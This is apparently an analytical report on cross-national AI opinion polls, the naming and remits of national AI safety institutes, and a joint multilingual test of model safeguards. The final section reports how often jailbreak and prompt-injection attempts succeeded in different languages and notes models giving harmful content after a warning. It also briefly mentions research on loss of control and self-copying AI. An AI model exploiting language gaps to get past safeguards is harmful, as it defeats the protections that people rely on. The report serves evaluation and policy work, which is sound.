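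Ipsos's online samples leave out most people over 74, and in Brazil they are more urban, educated and wealthy than the population. This probably makes the figures for nervousness too low, because Poushter and colleagues found more concern among people with less education, and more among older people in 18 of the 25 countries. But it can't explain the whole gap between Canada and either Italy or Brazil. People over 74 are about a seventh of Italian adults. If all of them were nervous, Italy's figure would rise from 45% to 53%, still 14 points below Canada's. If Ipsos missed a quarter of Brazilian adults and all of them were nervous, Brazil's figure would reach 56%.

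**Date.** Opinion on AI can move quickly in a year, but it doesn't usually move by 27 points in one country relative to another. Pew has repeated its question in the United States, where the share of people more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to the polling company SSRS. Nothing suggests that Italian opinion changed faster, though it might have.

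The difference in answer format can explain Canada's results, but it makes Italy's and Brazil's harder to explain. Many Canadians who feel both ways will have chosen Pew's middle option and also agreed with Ipsos that AI makes them nervous. If half of Canada's middle group did so, along with everyone who was mainly concerned, the total would be about 67%, which is what Ipsos found. In Italy and Brazil, however, fewer people told Ipsos they were nervous than had told Pew they were mainly concerned. Unless opinion changed, some people there who are more concerned than excited evidently don't consider themselves nervous. A habit of agreeing with pollsters wouldn't explain Brazil's result either, since researchers usually find that habit to be stronger in Latin America than in Canada, and it would have raised Brazil's figure.

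In Brazilian Portuguese, as in Italian, *nervoso* often means angry or irritable. If Ipsos used that word in both countries, people who worry about AI but don't get angry about it could truthfully have disagreed that it makes them *nervoso*. The Spanish edition of the Ipsos report introduces these feelings with *me ponen...* ("they make me..."), and *ponerse nervioso* describes getting worked up in the moment more than a lasting worry. Pew probably translated "concerned" as *preoccupato* in Italian and *preocupado* in Portuguese, the ordinary words for "worried", which are if anything a little stronger than the English.

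Translation can't fully explain the results, because Pew would have used much the same word in Spain, Argentina and Mexico, where 35% to 39% were mainly concerned. Brazilians seem more worried than their neighbours for some other reason. The two polls also asked about different things. Someone may be comfortable with the AI in a translation app and still dislike the idea of AI spreading through daily life.

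The swing is therefore most likely due to wording, including the difference between "products and services" and "increased use", with differences between the samples adding a few points. This is an inference from published totals, but an experiment could test it directly.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A pollster could randomly divide 4,000 Italians into four equal groups. Two groups would read a statement containing *nervoso* and two would read one containing *preoccupato*. For each word, one group's statement would be about products and services and the other's about the increased use of AI. Everyone would answer online in the same week on the same agree-or-disagree scale, so only the wording would differ. Comparing the 2,000 people who saw *nervoso* with the 2,000 who saw *preoccupato* would reveal any effect larger than about three percentage points.

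The pollster would need to run the same experiment in Canada with "nervous" and "worried". If replacing *preoccupato* with *nervoso* lowered the figure by 15 points in Italy, but the English swap lowered it by only three in Canada, the Italian translation would explain most of the gap. If the figure fell by 15 points in both countries, nervousness would be rarer than worry in both, and the translation would be fine.

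Further groups could answer by phone, or choose from Pew's three options, to measure those effects too. A cheaper way to test the translation alone is to give bilingual Italian speakers in Toronto the questionnaire in English or Italian, chosen at random. Any difference between the groups must then come from the language. However, these speakers may not understand *nervoso* as people in Naples do.

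Few ministries will pay for all this. A ministry that can afford only one extra question should ask about the same feeling in a different way. If the two sets of answers conflict, readers will at least know not to trust a ranking.

### Findings that survive a change of question

Two American pollsters, Pew and Gallup, published large surveys within a week of each other in September 2026, each covering 37 countries. Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that Pew found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of its countries, as Chalfant reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026). Both findings can be right, since a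 person can enjoy using AI and expect it to destroy jobs. But a politician who read only one of the polls would get a very different idea of the public mood depending on which one it was.

The two polls do agree on where people worry most. Lippert describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western ones. A third poll, by the British research firm Public First in June 2026, asked people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) reports that the United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany, while Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. Because the pattern appears with three different questions, one bad translation is unlikely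 to explain it.

Brazil is again hard to classify, because it ranks near the top for optimism in Public First's polling and near the top for concern in Pew's. Any description of Brazilians as hopeful or fearful about AI should include the question they were asked.

Part of the difference in concern between rich and poor countries may come from how much people know about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, awareness of AI was closely correlated with national income. About half of Americans and Germans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans. About a quarter of Indians didn't answer the question about concern and excitement. Low concern in India may mean that people aren't afraid of AI, or that they haven't thought about it. Pollsters can distinguish these explanations by publishing results for people who have heard of AI alongside the national totals.

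Differences between countries are also smaller than national rankings suggest. Bautista and colleagues used ISSP answers from about 42,000 people in 29 countries, including Israel, Taiwan and South Korea. The survey asked about AI taking jobs, riding in a driverless car and having an operation performed by a robot. Only 5–7% of the variation in the answers was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

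In most countries, the share of people worried about jobs was close to the average of 60%, and every country had both worried and unworried people. The Philippines, at 82%, and Finland, at 43%, were the extremes. A mistranslation that shifted everyone's answers in a country would be part of that 5–7%, so even a modest shift could make up much of what looks like a national difference.

Specific questions are probably easier to translate too, because a term like "driverless car" refers to the same thing in any language. They also pick up differences between uses of AI that a general question would miss. Japanese and South Korean respondents were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robot surgery, while Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars but not about surgery. However, the ISSP's interview dates vary widely, which makes countries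 harder to compare. Some institutes did their interviews in late 2022, when ChatGPT was new or not yet out, and others in early 2026.

Tracking trends within one country avoids most translation problems if the pollster keeps the same wording, because a flawed Italian question, for example, will usually be flawed in the same way each year. But trends also depend on which question is asked. Americans' concern about AI rose in Pew's polls between 2021 and 2025, while in many of the countries Ipsos surveyed, more people agreed in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows.

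### Do countries that fear cyberattacks also fear AI?

Officials in countries under attack may think of AI risk in terms of hackers. If the public does the same, countries that worry more about cyberattacks should also worry more about AI. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) has scores for both worries, based on online polls of 11,099 people in 11 countries in November 2025.

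For each of 32 risks, people answered five questions: how great the risk is to their country, whether it will grow in the next year, how bad the damage would be, how soon it could happen and how well prepared the country is. The pollsters convert the average answer to each question to a scale from 0 to 10, with better preparation scoring lower. They then add the five averages and double the total to get a score from 0 to 100.

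In the table, rank 1 is the highest score, and tied countries share the average of their ranks. The last column is each country's average over all the risks.

| Country | Cyberattacks (rank) | AI and robots (rank) | Squared difference in rank | Average of all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 75 (1) | 53 (6) | 25 | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 74 (2) | 56 (2) | 0 | 55 |
| Japan | 70 (3) | 47 (9) | 36 | 50 |
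| France | 66 (4.5) | 55 (3) | 2.25 | 56 |
| United States | 66 (4.5) | 58 (1) | 12.25 | 53 |
| Italy | 61 (6.5) | 51 (8) | 2.25 | 50 |
| South Africa | 61 (6.5) | 52 (7) | 0.25 | 54 |
| Brazil | 60 (8.5) | 54 (4.5) | 16 | 54 |
| Canada | 60 (8.5) | 54 (4.5) | 16 | 50 |
| India | 49 (10) | 45 (10) | 0 | 43 |
| China | 28 (11) | 23 (11) | 0 | 23 |

The squared differences add up to 110. With *n* countries, the rank correlation is

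1 − (6 × 110) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 660 / 1,320 = 0.5

This apparent moderate support for the idea depends almost entirely on China and India. The correlation falls to 0.33 without China and to 0.07 without either country. Even the correlation across all 11 countries could easily be due to chance, since with so few countries it would have to reach about 0.62 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

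China and India have such an effect because people there gave low scores to almost everything, as the average column shows. A fairer test is to subtract each country's average from its two scores, which shows whether people there fear cyberattacks and AI more than other things. The correlation between these adjusted scores is about −0.2. Germans and the Japanese rate cyberattacks as the most serious risk but AI slightly below their own average, while Canadians and Americans rate AI above theirs.

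These figures don't support the idea that fear of hackers spreads to AI, but they don't rule it out. Several AI scores are within a point or two of each other, so small errors would change the ranks. The index combines "autonomous robots" with AI, and some people may have been thinking of drones or factory machines. A correlation between countries also doesn't show whether the same individuals fear both. The pollsters could check that in the individual answers, which would be a much better test than 11 national averages.

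The index also leaves out Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan, Estonia and South Korea, where the idea is most plausible. The executive survey in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* covers 116 economies, so it is the obvious place to look for such countries. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders chose from a list of 34 risks the five they thought most likely to threaten their country in the next two years.

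This survey is a poor measure of fear of AI, especially in a country at war. Each leader could choose only five risks, so those facing a nearby army will leave AI out even if they are very worried about it. The report lists only the top five risks for each country, so a risk ranked sixth looks the same as one ranked last. The survey also averaged fewer than 100 respondents per economy, all of them in business.

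The two-year limit also matters. In a separate survey of more than 1,300 experts, the World Economic Forum asked about risks over both two years and ten. Harmful effects of AI ranked 30th out of 33 risks over two years but fifth over ten, the biggest rise of any risk. Cyber insecurity only fell from sixth to eighth. A two-year question will therefore make cyberattacks look more frightening than AI, even to people who expect AI to be the worse danger in the long run.

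### How far can answers from China be trusted?

Chinese respondents gave low scores to every risk in the Munich index. Their highest score was 38, and they gave cyberattacks 28, compared with 75 in Germany. The Munich Security Conference warns readers to treat the Chinese results with caution because people in autocracies may not feel free to say what they think.

The index's question on preparedness makes it particularly prone to this problem, because calling the country unprepared for a flood criticises the government in a way that rating the risk of one doesn't. Depending on the risk, between 8% and 17% of Chinese respondents called their country unprepared, compared with 26% to 58% in Germany.

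The low scores in China don't prove that respondents were afraid to answer honestly, though fear may have played a part. The range in India was 10% to 17%, almost the same as in China, and Indians can criticise their government with much less risk. Confidence in the state, national pride or a habit of avoiding the end of the scale could produce such answers in either country.

A list experiment can help measure how many people hide their opinion. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is not prepared for accidents with AI." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. The researcher then asks a third group about that statement directly. If only 15% agree openly, many people are hiding their opinion.

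Without such a check, comparing answers within China is safer than comparing China with other countries. Chinese respondents ranked the United States and trade wars as their greatest risks, and AI was about average among the risks they rated. If people understate every danger to a similar degree, that order may still be roughly right. Many questions have no answers from mainland China, because Pew's 2025 survey, the ISSP data and Public First's poll all exclude it.

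### Asking about loss of control

Most polls ask about AI in general, or about jobs or regulation. Public First's poll of more than 18,000 people is more relevant to AI safety. Just over a third of respondents put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse by bad actors, and many people described situations in which AI "takes control".

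So the fear exists well beyond specialist circles, in rich and poor countries. But Zhang and Johnson give no percentage for it, and the phrase "takes control" is ambiguous. People may have meant a machine that resists being switched off, a boss who lets software decide whom to dismiss, or a company that becomes too powerful. Someone who fears that people will gradually hand over their decisions to AI might not use the phrase.

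A survey designer can avoid much of this by describing the event instead of naming it, and by asking separately about attackers:

- "How likely is it that, within ten years, an AI system will cause serious harm and nobody will be able to stop or correct it?"
- "How likely is it that, within ten years, someone will deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm?"

In Italian, the first question could be *Secondo Lei, quanto è probabile che entro dieci anni un sistema di IA causi gravi danni e che nessuno riesca a fermarlo o a correggerlo?* This wording avoids *nervoso* and also *controllo*, which can also mean a check or an inspection. Half the respondents should get the questions in reverse order, because people who have just been asked about criminals may still have them in mind when they answer the question about a system that nobody can stop.

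The wording still needs testing in cognitive interviews in every language. "Nobody will be able to stop it" could make some people think of a computer virus, or of a foreign government that refuses to switch its system off. If it does, the designer can add "not even the people who run it". The questions also cover only sudden, visible harm, so gradual dependence on AI needs its own question, such as whether people will still be able to overrule AI systems in hospitals, banks and government offices in ten years.

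## Naming a national AI safety institute and setting its remit

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI and advises government, whatever its official name. The wording a government chooses when it founds one is hard to change later, because it goes into a decree, a budget and other countries' contact lists. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names.

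### Ten bodies and their names

The table's British row is based on the AI Security Institute's pages. The American row is based on *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical standards. The Chinese row is based on *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The other rows give what governments announced or legislated when they set up the bodies, so a translator should check a current official page before citing them.

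| Place | Name in the local language | English name | Parent | First-listed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | English | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Monitor AI development; evaluate risks to national security and public safety |
| US | English | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Commerce Department, through NIST | Guidelines for measuring and improving security; voluntary standards |
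| Canada | Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation and industry ministry | Study the risks of advanced AI; develop ways to reduce them |
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (translations vary) | Secretariat for defence and national security, with the economy ministry | Analyse systemic risks to national security; support AI regulation |
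| Japan | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート | AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry, through its IT promotion agency | Develop criteria and methods for safety evaluation |
| South Korea | 인공지능안전연구소 | AI Safety Institute | Science ministry, through a research institute | Define and analyse AI safety risks; study policy |
| Singapore | English | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital ministry, with a university centre | Test and evaluate models; help design safer ones |
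| India | एआई सुरक्षा संस्थान | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Electronics and IT ministry | Research AI risks in Indian conditions |
| China | 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Unclear | Represent China in talks abroad; advise government |
| EU | Bureau de l'IA (French), Büro für Künstliche Intelligenz (German) | AI Office | European Commission | Build EU expertise; supervise general-purpose models |

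French *sécurité* corresponds to "safety" in the name of Canada's institute, but usually to "security" in English versions of the French institute's name. Hindi *suraksha* (सुरक्षा) can mean either. Japan borrowed both "safety" and "institute" from English for its institute's name, although Japanese has its own word for safety, *anzen* (安全), which officials use to describe the institute's work. Foreign colleagues can recognize the borrowed name immediately, but an older person in Japan may not understand from it what the institute does.

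Abbreviations can mislead too. From June 2025 until autumn 2026, the Canadian and American bodies were both abbreviated as CAISI, so anyone translating a document from those months has to check which country it came from.

### From "safety" to "security" in London

When the British AI Safety Institute opened, its stated aim was to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek, from social harms such as bias to people losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute.

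The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what "security" was meant to cover. It announces a new team on criminal misuse, working with the interior ministry, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it also quotes Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that the focus had been on security from the start.

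The published work shows how far that was true.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Planned tests of whether AI helps novices attack | Tests of new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5; a finding that the length of hacking tasks AI can finish alone doubles every few months |
| Loss of control | Part of the founding aim | Research on alignment, control and AI that copies itself; a report in May 2026 on whether AI will become harder to oversee |
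| Effects on society | Part of the founding aim | Research on manipulation and on society's resilience; a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science* |
| Crime | No separate team | A team on criminal misuse |
| Bias | Tests of whether chatbots' career advice varied with class and sex | No longer a focus |

So the AI Security Institute dropped bias and added crime, while most of its other topics continued or grew. Its 2026 publications include new work on oversight as well as hacking, so its research on loss of control was still active. One of them, about a partnership with Microsoft, even has "frontier AI safety" in its title. The list of topics is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many people work on each one, and an institute can leave a heading on its website after the staff have moved on.

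In a statement to Parliament ten days after Munich, Kyle warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lin and colleagues would class harm from a model that nobody intended as a safety problem, because they reserve "security" for attacks. In the institute's name, "security" seems to cover any harm serious enough to concern the security services, whether or not anyone intends it.

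People who went by the name alone understood the institute's remit differently. *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* (Infosecurity Magazine) said the institute would now be dedicated to countering "AI cyber threats", although the government's first example was chemical and biological weapons. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from an American research group (AI Now Institute, 2025), took the institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military and security uses of advanced AI. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks. Both are natural readings of the word "security", and neither would lead anyone to expect a report on AI oversight.

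In languages that use one word for both "safety" and "security", a literal translation hides the institute's change of name. In Spanish, it is the *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA* both before and after the change. The Chinese name, 人工智能安全研究所, also stays the same unless the translator adopts Zhao's *anbao* (安保) and writes 人工智能安保研究所. In print, the translator can add the English words "Safety" and "Security" in brackets. On the radio, it's better to describe the change by saying that the institute will stop studying bias and start studying crime.

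### Two renamings in Washington

The American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name without replacing it. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulations had been "used under the guise of national security". Four months earlier, according to Singer and colleagues, Vice President JD Vance had said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. To this administration, "safety" had evidently come to mean its predecessor's rules.

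Lutnick told the centre to write security guidelines, help industry with voluntary standards, and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also had to compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, coordinate with other agencies, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The list doesn't mention bias or loss of control.

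Commentators disagreed about how much had changed when the US institute was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was pleased that the institute would continue its "core mission under a new name".

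NIST keeps a single list of the body's publications under all its names. As the Safety Institute, the body published draft guidelines for developers, studied AI agents and tested a model jointly with the British before release. As the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it worked on the statistics of model evaluations, monitoring models after release and standards for agents, and ran another joint test with the British. It also evaluated a series of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

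MacKenzie was therefore right that testing would continue, and Carvao was right that the priorities had changed. The clearest change is the reports on Chinese models, which could be foreseen from Lutnick's list of tasks but not from the words "standards" and "innovation" in the new name.

The second renaming followed in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The legal definition of the technology stayed the same, and the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The State Department then extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official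 communications*, 2026). By 12 October the testing centre had its present name, which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The renaming was close to a natural experiment, because the centre kept its remit. NIST lists the same six tasks in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's first publications since the renaming could have appeared under the old name. They cover how to respond to incidents during training and testing, and how to measure "SI-driven uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

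Management problems affected the centre far more in 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In August, before the renaming, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test reports. Officials later asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. In November the Associated Press still described the research as unpublished, but NIST's list includes items under the new name, so the pause in publishing was either partial or temporary.

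A literal translation of the new name would mislead, as with the "SI" dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Until the wording settles, a translator could write "the US government's AI testing centre (CAISSI)" and mention the two earlier names in a note.

### One Chinese body under two names

China's counterpart appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In English it is called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network".

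The body's English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. The English name makes it sound like one of the foreign safety institutes, which is how its representatives introduced it abroad. The Chinese name echoes the official formula of equal emphasis on development and *anquan* (安全), so an official in Beijing will find nothing in it that conflicts with economic growth.

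The reversal was probably deliberate. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations with the English name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation. Five months later, the English name put "safety" first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home, and that they may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promoted the new body, still called it a "Network" in an English article at the time of the launch.

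A statement that the association shared at the launch has similar differences. Singer and colleagues print both versions.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | English version |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能发展和安全治理 | "AI development and *anquan* governance" | "AI safety and governance" |
| 安全研究网络 | "*anquan* research networks" | "associations" |
| 分发 | "distribution" of dangerous models | "proliferation" |
| 进行预警 | "give early warning" | "set early warning thresholds" |

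The English in the first row, which covers what countries want to cooperate on, omits "development". "Proliferation" will remind Western readers of nuclear weapons, which "distribution" wouldn't. The last row could cause the most trouble, because a model either crosses a threshold or doesn't. A foreign negotiator might ask where China proposes to set the threshold, when the Chinese text only calls for warnings. Some of these changes may be ordinary loose translation, but together they make the document more familiar to people in foreign safety institutes.

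The body grew out of several years of lobbying. A few Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s, and in 2023 some of China's best-known researchers signed international warnings about these risks. The British and American institutes then gave them a model. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese speakers liked the idea of a Chinese institute, and in July the Communist Party's leaders called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it.

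Setting up a network meant that nobody had to choose one institution over the others. The network includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry, among others. One of these research bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues think it may be there to represent the development side.

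In mid-2025 the association had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support but did not say which ministry provided it. The association has no laboratory of its own, but some of its members test models, both for content that the government objects to and for dangers such as help with making hazardous chemicals. A foreign institute that wants to run a joint test should therefore find out which member would do the work.

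### What the international network shares

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' founding *Mission Statement* of November 2024 makes AI safety the members' common purpose. The members promise to "drive technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance. "Alignment" here means that the institutes use compatible methods. If a translator uses the technical term for aligning an AI system, the promise to cooperate becomes a promise to do research on models' goals.

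At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as coordinator. The American institute had been the first chair. By the time of the meeting, both countries had removed "safety" from their own institutes' names, which must have made it harder to keep the word in the network's name. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Kenya and every place in the table of institutes above except China and India.

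"Measurement" and "evaluation" are much easier to translate than "safety", which can suggest cybersecurity in one country and product safety in another. But neither word conveys a purpose, since measuring how well a chatbot sells insurance is also AI evaluation. A government that uses these terms therefore has to specify elsewhere which harms it wants to prevent.

Members with different remits can still share methods. A French official who reports to a defence secretariat and a Singaporean researcher at a university can agree on how often to repeat a test even if they disagree about which danger matters most. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that members have agreed on practices for automated evaluations, in which software puts questions to a model and marks the answers. They published these practices with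 a list of open questions. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* says they continued this work in Seoul and produced a best-practice document. Members have also run joint tests in several languages.

Results are harder to share. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the prompts that produced the answer are dangerous too, and a member institute whose parent body is a security agency may classify them. Members may also disagree about what counts as a failure. An answer that insults a religion could fail a broad safety test in one country and fall outside the institute's remit in another. Joint reports should therefore publish the method and the scores and leave each government to decide what is acceptable.

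### Do the names matter?

The British and American cases largely support the sceptical view that politicians decide what they want and then pick a name to suit, so founders and translators needn't worry much about it. Britain's institute continued its research on loss of control after "safety" was dropped from its name, and the second renaming of the American centre did not change its tasks. Money and directors affected the work more than the names did.

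The sceptic's argument applies to people inside an institute, who know its work, but outsiders often have only the name to go on. Journalists expected a cyber agency in London, and a job applicant or a foreign ministry could make the same mistake. The name's effect is probably strongest abroad, where people see it in translation and few will read the remit. No one has measured this effect, but a survey could do so cheaply by showing people different names for the same institute and asking what it does.

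A founder should therefore spend more time on the remit than on the name, and choose a name that doesn't contradict it.

### Choices for a new institute

**Choosing a civil or a security parent agency.** A security agency already knows which weapons recipes are dangerous and can protect companies' secrets, but its secrecy is a drawback. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that, under an American order of June 2026, the National Security Agency and two other bodies are to develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Outside researchers can't check a secret benchmark, and foreign institutes can't repeat it in their own languages. In a country with one word for safety and security, a security parent agency will also lead people to assume that the institute deals with attackers.

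An institute is usually better placed in a science or industry ministry, provided it has a written right to classified help. The American centre's remit is a workable model, since the centre runs unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence and energy departments. But in a small country under constant cyberattack, the cyber agency may employ the only people able to do the tests. The institute can then start there, but its remit should explicitly include harm that involves no attacker.

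Placing the institute close to the head of government has its own potential benefits and risks. Some people told the Associated Press that it could bring the American centre more prominence and perhaps money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings. A legal duty to publish results would reduce that danger, whichever body oversaw the institute.

For a small institute, a remit limited to a few severe harms seems wiser than a broad one, as long as the government names another body for the rest. A team of 20 that has to cover everything will do most of it badly. A narrow remit may be hard to explain to voters, though, because bias, deepfakes and privacy problems affect far more people today than AI-designed weapons do. Britain's press release excluded bias from its institute's focus without naming another body to take it on.

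An English name or a loanword makes the institute easy to find and shows that it belongs with other countries' AI safety institutes. A local name is better for citizens and judges, who have to understand what the institute may do. The founding law can set both a local name and an official English one. Without an official English name, foreign journalists will invent one, and they will have to guess between "Safety" and "Security" when translating from languages such as Spanish and Ukrainian, which use one word for both.

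France's solution of putting "evaluation" in the name is worth copying. An *Instituto de Evaluación de la IA* sounds less like a police unit than an *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA*, and the remit can then supply the purpose:

*El instituto evalúa los sistemas avanzados de IA para prevenir daños graves, tanto si alguien los causa intencionadamente como si no.*

In English, this is "The institute evaluates advanced AI systems to prevent serious harm, whether or not anyone causes it intentionally." It covers accidents, misuse and loss of control without using *seguridad*. It doesn't cover the theft of models, so an institute meant to help companies protect their systems needs a second sentence for that. If both sentences are in a law, a minister who later renames the institute will still need parliament's consent to change its work.

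## Testing model safeguards in local languages

An institute with a clear remit still has to find out whether the models people use will refuse dangerous requests in the languages those people speak. Its staff need test prompts and criteria for marking the answers, and a definition of "serious harm" provides neither.

Testers begin by dividing "safety" into kinds of harm, such as violent crime or invasion of privacy. They then need prompts, which are the questions or instructions they give the model. They can translate an existing set, rewrite it for local conditions or start from scratch. For each prompt, they decide what counts as an acceptable answer, which may depend on local law and manners. Having native speakers mark the model's answers is slow and expensive, so testers often have another language model do the marking and use people to check it.

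### Ten languages and two models

The national institutes went through all these steps in a joint test that Singapore led in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutes and government offices from nine members took part. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages.

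The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts at jailbreaking or prompt injection, which formed a single category. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether the models would still give a relevant answer.

Vij and colleagues report over 6,000 newly translated prompts, but not every language has the full set. Canada's institute translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, none of them jailbreak attempts. Both models did worst on jailbreaks, so an overall score for Cantonese or Farsi isn't comparable with one for Korean.

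On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most other languages were slightly below those in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points. The table gives one finding per language and shows how often the automatic grader disagreed with the human graders.

| Language | Graders disagreed | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | 63.7% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against one model, compared with 26.3% in English |
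| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | The models handled about two-thirds of jailbreak attempts safely |
| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't |
| French | 8.3% | The average gap with English was about one point |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreak attempts succeeded only in Korean, and 29 only in English |
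| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models' scores differed by up to 31 points |
| Malay | 5% or less | Models sometimes gave a warning and then the harmful content |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | The models rarely answered entirely in Cantonese |
| English | 5% or less | Privacy scores were about 8 and 14 points below those of the best other language |

The privacy scores show that English wasn't always the safest language. It is also sometimes unclear which language a score describes. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Its score is useful for judging how safely it responds to Cantonese prompts, but is little evidence of how safely it writes in Cantonese.

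A model can also appear safe because it handles a language poorly. The Telugu grader marked many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, and some were too garbled to read. A better model might understand the same question and give a dangerous answer. Testers therefore need a separate label for nonsense, and the institutes added one, "N.A.", during the exercise.

The results are only indicative, since they come from a single run in each language and most languages had few graders.

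### Prompts that lost their point

One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, "copy", which also describes a pupil copying a sentence from the blackboard. If a model agrees to the Malay request, that doesn't show it would help with forgery.

Another prompt involved translating the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay translator changed "Hello" to "Helo" when translating the prompt, and the model declined because "Helo" isn't an English word. A hurried grader could have recorded this refusal as evidence of a working safeguard.

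A prompt involving T. S. Eliot was meant to test respect for copyright. But the Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired at the start of 2016. Even a perfect translation of the prompt could not have tested for copyright violations there.

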